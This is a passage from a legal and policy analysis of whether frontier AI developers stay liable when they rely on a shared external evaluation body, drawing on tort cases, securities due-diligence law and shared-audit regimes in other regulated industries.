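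Even if its duty were non-delegable, the developer would have a defence if the evaluator had been careful. In a companion case, the Supreme Court of California (1968) explained that a car owner would not be in breach if neither he nor the people who maintained his brakes had been negligent. The hospital would likewise lose if competent testers could not have found the dangerous ability with the methods of the time.

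Traynor relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Its categories fit AI evaluations unevenly:

- Under the "peculiar risk" rule, someone who hires a contractor for work that will be dangerous without special precautions answers for a failure to take them. Testing does not itself create the hospital's risk, because releasing the model does. The rule fits the organisations attacked during Irregular's tests better, because there the testing itself was dangerous. But the version that Traynor cites concerns the risk of bodily harm, and those organisations suffered intrusions into their computers.
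- A related rule covers activities that threaten death or serious injury unless someone carefully maintains the equipment. This was one of the two rules that Traynor applied to Rath's brakes. A court would have to treat evaluating a model as similar to maintaining or inspecting a machine.
- A person whom a statute requires to provide "specified safeguards or precautions" answers for a contractor's failure to provide them. Traynor applied this rule too. California's vehicle code required working brakes, whereas SB 53 lets each developer write most of its own framework. A developer could say that the statute therefore specifies no particular test.
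- For abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, the law imposes strict liability, and hiring a contractor does not avoid it. If releasing a frontier model belonged here, the developer would pay even if the body had tested it perfectly.

Some scholars want AI to fall under this last rule. Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is usually a better fit, because frontier models produce large benefits for people other than their developers and customers, and strict liability could discourage developers from providing those benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a narrower form of strict liability, in which the developer alone would pay, up to a limit, for certain catastrophic accidents, whether or not it or its evaluator had been careless.

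### Whether the developer owes strangers any duty

All this assumes that the developer owes a duty of care to the people harmed, since otherwise it would have no such duty to delegate.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence clearly applies to developers, because it generally covers activities that pose a foreseeable risk of injury. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says some form of tort liability almost certainly already applies to developers for at least some harms, though the law varies from state to state. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says only that developers "may" owe a duty to third parties, and notes that harm from autonomous AI agents can be hard to foresee.

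The type of harm also matters, because negligence law protects people against physical injury much more readily than against purely financial or emotional loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a faulty AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer. Under existing doctrine, the consumer might have no negligence claim even if the developer was careless. He thinks courts should widen the duty to cover such cases. In the hospital example, physically harmed patients would therefore have stronger claims than the hospital would for its cancelled appointments and lost income.

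A developer could also blame the criminals. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses the defence that a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. This defence is weaker if the developer had its model tested precisely because criminals might misuse it. The developer could answer that the evaluation body's report gave it good reason to think the model could not help them much. But if its duty were non-delegable, a court would probably ask what a careful evaluation would have revealed, not only what the developer learned from a careless one.

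A duty to act on warnings after release is less settled. A writer in *Lawfare* compares AI companies with therapists, who under the *Tarasoff* decision may have to protect someone a patient threatens. Courts would probably decide case by case, depending on what a company knew about the danger and how reliable that information was. A shared body that had finished its tests months earlier could not perform this duty for the developer.

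### The best case on each side

No known court ruling decides whether a developer is liable for an outside evaluator's negligence. Lawsuits over frontier models are recent, and few have produced rulings. Ramakrishnan lists a dozen but cites only one ruling from them, a Florida federal court's 2025 refusal to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. That case concerned a chatbot's effect on a teenager, and by January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle.

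A lawyer for the patients could compare two hospitals that criminals attack using models from different developers. In both cases a tester had left the same step limit on, but the first developer employed its tester, while the second used SAFA. Under the ordinary rule, only the first hospital's patients could recover damages from the developer, although the mistake was identical and neither group had any say in who did the testing. Lady Hale, who agreed with Sumption in *Woodland*, thought the law should avoid distinctions that would perplex ordinary people. She imagined three girls injured in similar swimming lessons and asked whether it made sense that two could sue their schools and the third could not. She also warned against treating the judges' words as a fixed code, which leaves some room for new cases.

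A lawyer would add that testing a model is part of deciding whether to release it, just as inspecting brakes is part of keeping a car safe. The developer chose to release the model and profits from it. If developers could pass liability for careless testing to a separate organisation, they would have a reason to choose one with too little money to pay victims. California's legislature also found in SB 53 that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

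The developer's lawyer would answer that non-delegable duties are exceptions, and that danger alone does not justify a new one. The hospital was never in the developer's care. An evaluation provides information, and the developer is already responsible for using it carefully. If the developer chose a bad evaluator, hid relevant facts or ignored a worrying result, the patients could sue it for that. They might also be able to sue the evaluator, though it is uncertain whether an evaluator owes any duty to strangers.

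Non-delegable liability might also discourage useful testing, because a developer would be liable for mistakes by people it did not manage. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. But a developer that avoided outside testing would still be liable for its own testers' mistakes, and a court might think it careless to have released a powerful model without a second opinion. Non-delegability would therefore remove one legal advantage of outside testing, but would not necessarily make it worse than testing in-house.

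An English court following *Woodland* would probably reject the patients' argument based on their relationship with the developer, leaving them to rely on the doubtful category of hazardous work. They would have a better chance in California, where *Maloney* let a stranger recover for a contractor's mistake that the defendant could not have noticed. Even there, a court would have to extend a rule about car brakes to a technology whose dangers are much harder to test for.

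If the patients won, the developer could try to recover the money under its contract with SAFA. But if SAFA didn't have enough insurance, it might have to ask its members for the funds. The developer would then pay part of its own reimbursement, and its competitors would pay the rest.

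## When relying on another's evaluation counts as reasonable care

If the developer's duty of care is ordinary rather than non-delegable, the hospital must prove that the developer itself was careless. Much of the argument will then be about whether the developer acted reasonably in trusting the body's report.

American securities law covers this question in unusual detail because people who sell shares and bonds to the public constantly rely on accountants' work without repeating it.

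### Two defences in section 11

A company that offers securities to the American public normally files a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business and finances. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code) lets buyers sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or omission. They can sue the people who signed it, the company's directors, the accountants who certified parts of it, and the underwriters, which are banks that buy the securities from the company and resell them.

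The company itself cannot escape liability by proving that it was diligent. The other defendants can, but what they must prove depends on whether an expert vouched for the false statement, as Judge Cote (2004), in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, explained:

- If the statement rested on an expert's authority, as audited accounts do, a defendant other than the expert must show that he did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. He need not have investigated it.
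- For every other part, he must show that he made a reasonable investigation, and that he then believed the statement was true and had reasonable ground to.

In both cases the standard is that of "a prudent man in the management of his own property". The defendant bears the burden of proof, according to the law firm Bracewell's guide *Section 11 in Review* (2024).

An expert's name on a document is not enough for the easier defence of reliance on an expert. Arthur Andersen audited the annual accounts of the telephone company WorldCom but gave its quarterly figures only a limited review. It then told the underwriters in "comfort letters" that it had noticed nothing to suggest a problem. Judge Cote held that the underwriters could treat the audits as expert statements, but not the comfort letters. The letters were important evidence of diligence but were insufficient alone. A clean result from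 a three-week test of a model through an API is closer to a comfort letter than to an audit, because it too means that a limited search found nothing alarming.

In 1979, the SEC assured accountants that they would not be liable under section 11 for reviewing quarterly figures. It also decided that underwriters could not rely on those reviews as expert opinions, so underwriters got no special protection from reviews for which the accountants themselves were not liable under section 11.

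Section 11 would not govern the hospital's claim, so a court could draw on it only by analogy. The analogy may also be too favourable to developers. An underwriter checks another company from the outside, whereas a developer usually knows its own model better than any evaluator does. In that respect the developer resembles the company that issues the securities, which has no diligence defence.

### BarChris and the underwriters who left the checking to others

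BarChris built bowling alleys. Its sales grew from about $800,000 in 1956 to more than $9 million in 1960. It sold bonds in May 1961 and filed for bankruptcy 17 months later.

Drexel led the eight investment banks that underwrote the bonds. The others left the investigation to Drexel, which relied on its lawyers to check the documents. A junior lawyer spent one day at BarChris, mostly reading the directors' minutes. He asked for the major contracts but could later remember seeing only an insurance policy. When the senior lawyer learned that some executive committee meetings had not been written up, he accepted the treasurer's assurance that they had been routine. The committee had in fact discussed customers who were not paying. The senior lawyer had insisted that the figure for unfilled orders be "hard and fast", but he never asked to see the orders. The prospectus put them at $6.9 million,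 about $4.5 million too high.

In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968), Judge McLean held that it was not enough to ask sensible questions and accept the answers. Drexel had delegated the examination to its lawyers and had to "bear the consequences of their failure". The other banks, which had done nothing themselves, had to bear them too. All of them honestly believed the prospectus but had no reasonable ground for doing so.

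The 1960 accounts, which the accounting firm Peat, Marwick had audited, also contained errors. The auditors had counted one alley as sold although BarChris still had it, partly because the alley appeared in the records under two names. The accountant who did most of the work was on his first job as a senior and had no experience of the bowling industry. Peat, Marwick failed to prove that it had investigated the supposed sale properly, but the underwriting banks kept their defence for these accounts because they had no reason to doubt them.

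A member of a shared body could similarly be excused for an expert's hidden mistake in a test. Its excuse would be weaker if every member had assumed that another had checked the body's test environment, and none had.

McLean also expected people to check what they could check easily. Grant, a BarChris director and a partner in the company's law firm, wrote much of the prospectus by copying an earlier one, although statements that were true in January were no longer true in May. The prospectus stated that his firm had received $13,000 in fees, but BarChris still owed $8,711 of that amount. Grant could have learned this from his firm's bookkeeper, and it might have alerted him to how short of cash the company was. McLean thought it unreasonable to demand an audit from Grant, but reasonable to demand that he check "matters easily verifiable". For a developer, these would include whether the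 model it is about to release is the one the body tested.

### Red flags at WorldCom

In May 2001, WorldCom sold $11.9 billion of bonds, then the largest public debt offering in American history. Weeks earlier, its executives had begun to hide operating costs by recording them as investments, starting with $771 million. After the company collapsed in 2002, investors sued the banks that had underwritten this offering and another from 2000. The banks argued that they could rely on the audits by Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's auditor, unless they had clear and direct notice of an accounting problem.

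Cote rejected that standard. Underwriters may not rely blindly on an audit, and a red flag is any information that strips them of confidence in the audited figures, whether or not it concerns accounting. By the investors' calculations, WorldCom spent a much smaller share of its revenue on carrying calls and data than its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. The banks pointed out that these figures were public and that nobody else had taken them as a sign of fraud. Cote answered that underwriters had to apply their own expertise. She did not find the banks liable, but left a jury to decide whether a prudent person would have investigated.

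She did dismiss one alleged red flag. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed so heavily against his shares that a fall in their price could ruin him, and the banks knew it. But they had no reason to think he was dishonest, and a motive for fraud was not enough to count as a red flag. By the same reasoning, a member could rely on a shared evaluation body that its members fund, unless the member saw some sign that the funding had affected the results.

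Other facts concerned the banks' own investigation. In February 2001 several of them had privately downgraded WorldCom's credit rating, and there was evidence that some then tried to reduce their own exposure to its debt while preparing to sell its bonds to the public. A developer would likewise find it hard to explain why it assured customers that the evaluation body had cleared a model while restricting that model in its own offices because of security worries.

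The comfort letter for the 2001 offering also lacked Andersen's earlier assurance that it knew of no material changes needed to meet accounting rules. A banker at Salomon Smith Barney thought it important to understand why Andersen had left it out, but advised against getting "too vocal" because WorldCom was "a bear to deal with on that subject".

Cote contrasted this kind of case with *Software Toolworks*, a 1994 appeal involving underwriters who had found a memo about a backdated contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, obtained written confirmation of particular contracts, and asked other accounting firms about the accounting method. The appeal court held that this response was reasonable, but noted that the underwriters could not have relied on the audit if they had found the memo and done nothing.

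Under section 11, a bank that makes no reasonable investigation loses this defence even if an investigation would have found nothing. Negligence law is more favourable to defendants here, because the hospital would normally have to prove that more care would have prevented its injury.

### SEC Rule 176 and the pressure to move quickly

In the early 1980s the SEC let large companies reuse their earlier filings when offering securities, which cut preparation time from weeks to as little as hours. Underwriters feared that they could no longer investigate properly and that companies would choose competitors willing to investigate less. Some wanted a safe harbour from liability for statements in the reused filings.

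SEC Rule 176 lists circumstances that bear on whether an investigation or belief was reasonable. They include the type of company and security, the defendant's role, the information available, and reasonable reliance on people "whose duties should have given them knowledge of the particular facts" (SEC, 2014). The rule was still in the SEC's regulations in April 2024 (SEC, 2024).

A shared body's testers have that kind of knowledge about their own tests, but not about a model's training data or its behaviour inside the company. A developer therefore could not reasonably treat the body's silence on those subjects as reassurance.

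The SEC rejected competitive pressure as an excuse, telling underwriters that they were "never compelled to proceed" before finishing their work. Critics whom Cote cites thought this unrealistic, and one law professor saw a strong practical case for making underwriters liable only for recklessness. An AI developer has less reason to complain about time pressure. An underwriter that asks for another week may lose the whole deal, but a developer that waits a week can still sell its model, even if a rival launches first.

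### The T.J. Hooper and an industry with one evaluator

A developer could also argue that it had done what every other developer does. In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned them, but the only receivers aboard belonged to the captains and did not work. Most tug owners did not supply radios, though one line did. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs unfit for the voyage because reliable sets were available at small cost. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but thought that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Following industry practice is therefore evidence of care but not proof of it, much as an audit under California's SB 813 is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive.

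Common practice is weaker evidence of reasonable care if the whole industry uses one evaluation body. It is persuasive partly because many businesses, each with its own money at stake, have reached the same conclusion. If three developers design a body together and the rest join it, their agreement may reflect a single decision. It would also be harder to show that the practice was inadequate, because there might be no developer with a better practice to compare it with, like the tug line that had fitted radios. Governments, non-profits and developers outside the body could supply that comparison if they used better tests.

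A careful evaluation body with excellent staff would still help its members in court, since a hospital would struggle to show that anyone knew of a better test. But common practice would probably hurt a developer that didn't use the body more than it would help one that did, because a developer that didn't would have to explain why it omitted a precaution that all its competitors took, while one that did would still have to show that the precaution was adequate.

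### A test for members

No court has set out a test for reliance on AI evaluations. The securities cases and *The T.J. Hooper* suggest that a member can reasonably rely on a shared body's finding if it meets five conditions:

- The body is competent to do this kind of test. Members who help run it will often know if it is short of staff or has made similar mistakes before, so they can't plead an outsider's ignorance.
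- The scope of the evaluation matches the risk. A finding about biological weapons says nothing about hacking, and a brief search supports less confidence than a long one.
- The member gave the body full and truthful information, including its best elicitation methods and any worrying results of its own. A developer that misled its evaluator has a reason to doubt the answer.
- The result still describes the model on the day of release. Section 11 likewise judges a defendant's belief on the day the registration statement takes effect, which may be months after the audit.
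- The member has followed up any red flags until it has a good explanation for them.

A member that fails one of these conditions may still be able to take reasonable care by filling the gap with its own tests, but it can't defend the release with the body's report alone.

### Two developers with the same report

Suppose two developers, Larch and Rowan, submit similar models to a competent shared evaluation body. Each receives a report that its model, with safeguards off, completed 2 of 20 simulated break-ins within a limit of 500 steps. Both reports are wrong because the tester had left the limit at 50. Criminals later use each model to attack a hospital.

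Larch had given the body the release version of its model, its best tools and all its own test results. A week before launch, a Larch engineer saw the model break into a practice server that should have been too difficult for it. Larch postponed the launch, told the body, and discovered that the server still had its factory password. Larch set a proper password and repeated the exercise 20 times, and the model failed each time. It then confirmed that the version it was releasing matched the one in the report.

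Rowan had also submitted the release version but withheld a commercially valuable tool. Its security team had used that tool and seen the model complete 9 of 20 similar break-ins. A manager who knew both results wrote that the body's figure was the official one and that nobody should reopen the question before launch.

Larch probably took reasonable care, because it could have discovered that the report stated the wrong limit only from the body's internal logs. Rowan probably did not, because it knew of a much worse result and knew that the body had lacked the tool that produced it, yet chose not to find out which figure was right. Rowan's managers may have sincerely believed the lower figure, but sincere belief is not enough, as it was not for Drexel when it believed the prospectus.

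Small changes in the facts would reverse these outcomes. If Larch's report had stated a limit of 50 steps, and Larch's engineers knew that the model often needed hundreds, Larch should have noticed the problem when reading it. If Rowan had shared its tool and its result, and the body had shown that the model had trained on those exercises, Rowan could have relied on the body too.

### Whether these checks cancel the savings

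Members may object that sharing an evaluator has little point if each of them has to investigate again. The WorldCom banks made the same objection, warning that underwriters would have to hire their own accountants to redo the auditor's work. Cote answered that many kinds of inquiry were possible between collecting a comfort letter and auditing the company again.

Most of the checks in Larch's case were cheap compared with the tests themselves. Suppose a set of cyber tests costs $5 million to design and build and $400,000 to run on one model. Five developers working separately would spend $27 million to test one model each, while a shared body could do it for $7 million. If each developer then spent $100,000 on its own checks, the total would be $7.5 million, and they would keep $19.5 million of the $20 million saving. These figures are invented, but the saving will be large whenever tests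 cost much more to build than to run and check.

The objection is stronger when red flags are common. A large developer may see hundreds of odd results before a launch, and investigating all of them as thoroughly as Larch did could take months. It would have to choose which to investigate, giving priority to those that contradict the body's finding on a severe risk. A court should allow for some reasonable mistakes in that choice.

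Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell argued more broadly, in a 1981 dissent that Cote quotes, that relying on accounts certified by public accountants is reasonable almost by definition, and that the accountants should be responsible for their own breaches. But auditors work to established professional standards, and investors can sue them under section 11. AI evaluators have no equally settled standards, and it is uncertain whether people harmed by a model could sue the evaluators.

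Developers may also avoid looking for red flags. If Rowan's security team had never run its 20 exercises, Rowan would have had no contradictory result to explain. Courts could discourage this by treating a failure to run ordinary internal tests as careless in itself, especially if the developer had run them on its earlier models.

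## How other industries share assessments, and who stays responsible

A court decides whether a developer reasonably relied on a shared body only after someone has been harmed. Regulators of older industries have often settled this in advance by specifying which duties a firm keeps when it uses others' assessments. Most of these rules let firms share the work but keep each firm responsible for it. A few relieve a firm of a particular task once someone else takes it on.

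All of these rules concern duties that a regulator enforces, not who must compensate an injured person. They still show what lawmakers have required in return for relieving a firm of responsibility.

### Joint audits of nuclear suppliers

American nuclear plants buy pumps, valves and electronics that have to work in an emergency. Federal regulations require a company that runs a plant, or applies to run one, to have a quality assurance programme, a system of checks that safety equipment will perform as designed. Under Criterion I of Appendix B to Part 50, the company may delegate the work to "contractors, agents, or consultants", but it "shall retain responsibility" for the programme. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, listed this rule as current in August 2026. eCFR's *Quality assurance organization* has almost the same wording for companies that store spent fuel.

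Many nuclear plants buy from the same suppliers, so sending auditors from each plant would be wasteful. In 1989 the utilities formed the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) to audit suppliers together. Every American nuclear utility and several foreign ones took part, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) and Industry Interactions*. Another industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, reviews the plants themselves.

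One utility leads each audit. The team leader normally arranges a date with the supplier six to eight months ahead (Larson, 2022, *Audit Team & Supplier Interface*). Ninety days before the audit, all NUPIC users get a notice with a draft worksheet and a request for input, so a utility that buys an unusual part from the supplier can ask the team to look at that part.

The NRC accepts these joint audits as an alternative to its own supplier inspection programme, and it sometimes sends staff to observe them. The NRC reports that its staff observed three NUPIC audits and carried out 18 inspections in the 2023 fiscal year.

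A utility must do more than file the report. Under the NRC's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements*, applicants that delegate major parts of their programme must describe how they still exercise responsibility for the whole, including how much their managers supervise the work and how they decide how many people that takes. According to a 2026 NRC document, a plant must also keep evidence of the specific requirements that each purchased item met. A joint audit of a supplier's valves would not provide that evidence for a batch of its circuit breakers.

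If the audit team misses a bad weld in the supplier's pumps, every utility that installed one of those pumps has a defect in its own programme. The NRC can hold each utility responsible, even though another company led the audit.

NUPIC is only a partial precedent for SAFA. Its competitors or near-competitors share expert staff while a public regulator observes, but they are customers checking somebody else's product, whereas SAFA's members would submit their own. The nearest AI equivalent of NUPIC would be a group of hospitals that all use one model and jointly send auditors to its developer.

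### Pooled audits of banks' technology suppliers

European banks have a similar arrangement with the companies that run their computer systems. Regulators wanted each bank to be able to inspect its suppliers, but according to Computer Weekly, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not accept unrestricted visits from every client. The 2019 outsourcing guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA) therefore offered banks less direct ways to check their suppliers.

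One of these is the pooled audit, which *Guidelines on outsourcing* (Rummel, 2019) describes as an audit that several clients of the same supplier organise jointly and either perform themselves or appoint a third party to perform. The auditors must plan it carefully, because testing one client's systems could expose another client's data or interrupt its service. In 2026, an error in a test shared by Irregular's clients affected outsiders.

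A bank can also use certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides. It must consider their quality and, over time, "should not rely solely on these reports" but must do its own audit or hire its own auditor. In Rummel's presentation, this limit applies to certificates and reports but not to pooled audits, presumably because the clients in a pooled audit choose the auditor and can set the scope, while a supplier chooses who certifies it.

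The law firm Pinsent Masons stresses that a bank must satisfy itself that the certificates and reports are adequate, and that it remains responsible overall even when it relies on them. By this standard, a bank that bought a frontier model could treat a SAFA clearance as useful evidence from the supplier's side, but could not rely on such clearances year after year without looking further.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has covered banks' technology suppliers since January 2025, but a bank that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its own compliance under the act. Mondaq's *Third party risk management* (2025) reports that the European Banking Authority was consulting on new guidelines for suppliers outside DORA.

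### Checks on bank customers

Banks must check who their customers are, so that criminals cannot easily move money under false names. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for these checks, known as customer due diligence. Its Recommendation 17 lets countries allow a bank to rely on a third party for some of them, but "ultimate responsibility" remains with the bank (*Recommendation 17*, as published by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart).

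FATF distinguishes reliance from outsourcing. In outsourcing, a contractor checks the customer on the bank's behalf, under its control and using its procedures. In reliance, the third party usually has its own relationship with the customer and has already checked them using its own procedures. For example, if a customer of a bank in Lyon wants to open an account at a bank in Milan, the Milan bank might rely on the Lyon bank's checks.

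The Milan bank would have to obtain the essential information about him immediately. It would also have to ensure that it could get copies of his documents without delay and that somebody supervised the Lyon bank's checks. In return, some countries exempt the relying bank from doing its own checks at the start of the relationship, according to Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party*.

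The exemption does not cover what the customer does later. PayTechLaw's *Section 17 AMLA* explains, for example, that German law requires the bank itself to carry out continuous monitoring and the stricter checks for high-risk customers. The Lyon bank can confirm who the man is, but it cannot see that his new Milan account has started to receive large cash deposits. Similarly, once a model is in use, its developer can see activity that a shared body cannot.

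A bank that relies on a third party to check its customers can be in breach even if the checks were good. In 2017 the Central Bank of Ireland fined Bank of Ireland €3.15 million for twelve breaches of money-laundering rules. In one of them, the bank had relied on a third party to check 178 corporate customers under a contract that lacked the terms the law required. In its statement, the regulator did not suggest that any of the 178 had laundered money. Nobody has published how much of the fine related to these customers.

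### Supply-chain initiatives and timber

Two European laws on supply chains also let companies share the work without giving up responsibility. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers and to act on what they find. They can do this with the help of an industry initiative, such as a shared programme of factory audits. Under the 2024 text, a company that took part in an initiative could still be liable. Amendments in 2026 removed the directive's common rule on civil liability, so national law now largely determines when victims can sue.

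The EU Timber Regulation of 2010 gave shared assessors an official role. An importer had to assess the risk that its timber came from illegal logging. It could develop its own system for this or use that of a "monitoring organisation" recognised under the regulation. The monitoring organisation kept its system up to date, checked that importers used it properly, and notified the authorities of serious or repeated failures. National authorities checked the monitoring organisations.

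An importer that used such a system was still responsible for its own timber. It paid for a ready-made procedure but got no protection if the procedure failed. A large importer could write its own procedure, so it had little reason to buy one.

The Deforestation Regulation of 2023, which replaced the timber rules, has no monitoring organisations. Importers can use information from certification schemes when they assess risk, but a certificate does not replace their own due diligence. The EU probably dropped monitoring organisations partly because there was little incentive to use them. SAFA could face a similar problem if membership were costly and a clearance carried no legal weight, although members might still value the test results and the reputation.

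### Chemical tests that one company runs for others

American chemicals law relieves companies of testing that another company has already done. Under section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order tests of a chemical if it may present an unreasonable risk and there is too little information to judge. The order can apply to every company that makes or processes the chemical, so without this relief, twenty companies might each have to test the same solvent on rats.

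Section 4(c), codified in Title 15 of the US Code, avoids this. A company can apply for an exemption from testing, and the EPA must grant it if the company's chemical is equivalent to one that another company has tested, or is testing, under an EPA requirement, and if a further test would duplicate that testing.

The exempt company normally has to share the cost. If the two companies cannot agree on an amount, the EPA sets one under rules that must take account of their market shares and the effect on competition. Suppose a company with 75% of the market spends $2 million on a study, and a rival with the other 25% gets an exemption. If the EPA divided the cost by market share alone, the rival would pay $500,000. The duty to share the cost lasts for five years after the first company submits its results, or for as long as the EPA decides the work took, whichever is longer.

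Companies can also organise a joint test from the start. The EPA may let them name one company in the group, or a qualified third party, to run the test for all of them. EPA definitions reproduced by Lexaris include a "principal sponsor", who takes primary responsibility for directing the study and communicating with the agency.

When a company is exempt from a testing requirement because others are still doing the research, and none of them complies, the EPA must end the exemption after giving notice and the chance of a hearing. The company then has to meet the original requirement.

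The relief is also narrow, covering only "conducting tests and submitting information". If the study shows that the solvent damages the liver, the exempt company has as much reason to protect its workers as the company that paid for the testing.

### Drug trials and written transfers

A drug company that sponsors a clinical trial can hand over much more. It often hires a contract research organisation to run some or all of the trial. The US rule *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* lets the sponsor "transfer responsibility for any or all of the obligations" that the rules on experimental drugs place on it. CustomsMobile's entry of the same title has the same provision as of February 2026.

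The transfer must be in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some of its obligations, the document must describe each one transferred, and the sponsor keeps the rest. Suppose the document makes the research organisation responsible for inspecting the hospitals where the trial takes place, but does not mention reporting dangerous side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If a patient dies and nobody reports it, the sponsor has failed to report, even if it assumed that the research organisation would.

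FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 4* also requires the sponsor to submit a statement to the agency that names the research organisation, identifies the study and lists the transferred obligations. The FDA can then see in advance whom to ask about each task.

A 2001 edition of *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* requires the research organisation to comply with the regulations for whatever it takes on. If it fails, it faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor. A NUPIC audit team, by contrast, does not take over the other utilities' duties to the NRC.

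In practice, sponsors and contract research organizations (CROs) do not always divide responsibilities clearly. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011), Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an FDA official, identified "a lack of clarity in the transfer of obligations" and limited sponsor supervision during trials as sources of trouble for sponsors.

Problems also arise when the company doing the work does not fit the legal category. Redica, which sells regulatory information, describes a 25-day FDA inspection in 2010 of CoreLab Partners, a company that employed radiologists. CoreLab was not a contract research organisation, and inspectors wrote several findings as if it were the sponsor and the radiologists were clinical investigators. According to Redica, this happened because the FDA has to tie each finding to a rule that binds somebody, which is hard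 when the parties have moved the work to a company the rule does not clearly cover.

### One American bank relying on another

The American rule on customer identification begins much like FATF's but ends differently. A bank must have a written programme that lets it form a reasonable belief about who each customer is. It may rely on another financial institution for any part of the programme, on conditions set out in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*:

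- The customer has, or is opening, an account or similar relationship with the other institution.
- The reliance is reasonable in the circumstances.
- The other institution must have its own anti-money-laundering programme, and a federal financial regulator supervises it.
- The other institution signs a contract that requires it to certify every year that it has put its programme into effect and will carry out the checks in question.

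When the US Treasury and the bank regulators issued the rule, which took full effect in October 2003, they explained who is responsible if the other institution makes a mistake. The explanation is not in the regulation itself. A bank that can prove its reliance was reasonable and produce the contract and certificates "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure. Otherwise it remains "solely responsible".

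Suppose a clerk at the other bank accepts a customer's forged passport. The relying bank is protected if it had the right paperwork and no reason for doubt. If its own branch staff knew the customer under a different name, its reliance was probably unreasonable, which would leave it unprotected.

The regulators contrasted this with a bank that has an agent check identities. A car dealer who arranges a loan for a bank may look at the buyer's driving licence, but the bank is responsible for any mistake the dealer makes. The bank could instead rely on another federally regulated institution's check of the same buyer's licence, but that institution must run its own identification programme, whereas the dealer is only doing the bank's work.

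### Why some firms are relieved and others are not

Three features could explain why only some of these rules relieve the firm of responsibility. What is assessed may be the same for every firm, the law may hold the assessor responsible for its work, or a public authority may supervise the assessor.

| Arrangement | Is the subject the same for every firm? | Does the performer answer to a regulator for the work? | Does a public authority supervise the performer? | Is the firm relieved? |
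|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUPIC audits | The supplier is; the parts may differ | Not for other utilities' programmes | Partly: the NRC observes some audits | No |
| Pooled bank audits | The supplier is; the services may differ | Each bank answers only for itself | Banks yes; a hired auditor not necessarily | No |
| FATF reliance | Yes, the same customer | For its own checks on the customer | Yes | No |
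| EU supply-chain initiatives | Often the same factory | Usually not | Usually not | No |
| Timber monitoring organisations | The system is; the shipments differ | For running the system | Yes | No |
| Chemical test exemptions | Yes, an equivalent chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the test |
| Drug trial transfers | No, each drug is different | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the listed obligations |
| US bank reliance | Yes, the same customer | By law for its own programme; by contract for the relying bank's checks | Yes | Yes, if reliance was reasonable |

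Whether two assessments cover the same subject helps a regulator judge if the second would reveal anything new, but it has much less to do with who should answer if the first was wrong. A drug sponsor can transfer responsibility for a trial even though the new drug is unlike any other. A bank in Milan stays responsible for checking a customer from Lyon, although he is the same person in both cities.

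Answerability fits these cases better. In all three arrangements that relieve the firm, the regulator can still pursue someone else for related work. The company that tests a chemical has its own legal duty to do so, the contract research organisation has taken over the sponsor's duty, and the other bank must run its own identification programme. The US bank rule is the weakest example, because the other bank's obligation to do the relying bank's checks comes from a contract.

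All three also have public supervision. But FATF requires both features and still leaves the relying bank responsible, and timber monitoring organisations had official supervisors too. Judging from this small, hand-picked sample of eight arrangements, relief may require a supervised performer that answers for its work, but that is clearly not enough, because lawmakers must also decide to grant relief.

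American regulators released the relying bank from responsibility and FATF did not, plausibly because their rules differ in scope. FATF writes standards for many countries, and a bank may rely on a firm abroad whose supervisor is weak. The American rule covers only institutions under federal regulators, who expected to share information and cooperate in checking that everyone met the conditions. A regulator gives up less by releasing one bank if it or another federal regulator can inspect the institution that bank relied on.

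Whether a regulator reviews the assessment afterwards may also matter. Drug sponsors can transfer all their obligations for a trial, but they cannot sell the drug until the FDA has reviewed the evidence and approved it. No federal agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. A law that let developers transfer their testing duties in the same way would remove one of the few parties with a duty to examine the results closely.

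### What would have to be true of a shared AI body

For a shared body's work to discharge a developer's regulatory duty, the rules that do relieve firms point to five conditions:

- A law permits it, for a task that the law or a written transfer identifies.
- The body answers to a regulator if it does that task badly.
- The regulator supervises the body closely enough to notice.
- The result applies to the model that the developer actually releases.
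- The developer gave the body what it needed and had no good reason to doubt the result. The relief ends if the body never does the work.

SAFA, as planned by its founders, would fail the first three. No law lets it take over a member's duty, no regulator could penalise it for careless testing, and the companies were setting it up without government oversight. Even if its agreements with members copied the drug rule word for word, they would not bind a regulator that had never agreed to hold SAFA responsible instead of the developer.

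Whether the body's results apply to a particular developer depends on what the body studied. Suppose SAFA pays for a $3 million study of how far novices get with ordinary laboratory work, and where they usually fail. The findings would apply equally to every developer, because they are about people and laboratories. If a law required every developer to do such research, it could reasonably exempt those that shared the cost, as the EPA does with chemicals. An authority might have to set the shares, because an equal split among five members could be trivial for Google but ruinous for a start-up.

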